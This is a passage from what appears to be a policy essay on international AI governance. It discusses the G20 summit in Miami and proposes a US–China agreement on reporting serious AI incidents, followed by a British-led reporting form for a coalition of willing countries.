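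The G20 summit in Miami is unlikely to produce a common rule on AI. The United States has cut the G20's sixteen working groups to four tracks and put deregulation at the centre of the agenda, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. AI appears on that agenda mainly as a source of innovation. The summit matters more as a chance for Trump and Xi to talk. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to come, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). But in Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026), he said only that China would be represented.

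A narrow agreement between the United States and China is the most plausible first step, such as a one-page text that defines a serious AI incident and names the offices that will report one. It would not require inspectors, and it would not require a new American law if it only committed the two governments to share what they already knew.

Britain could next propose a common reporting form to the G20, drawing on the experience of its AI Security Institute. The United States and China are both members, and because the G20 works by consensus, either could block the form. Britain could then offer it to a coalition of willing countries, as Canada did with the landmine ban, and allow the United States and China, whose companies would have the most to report, to join later.
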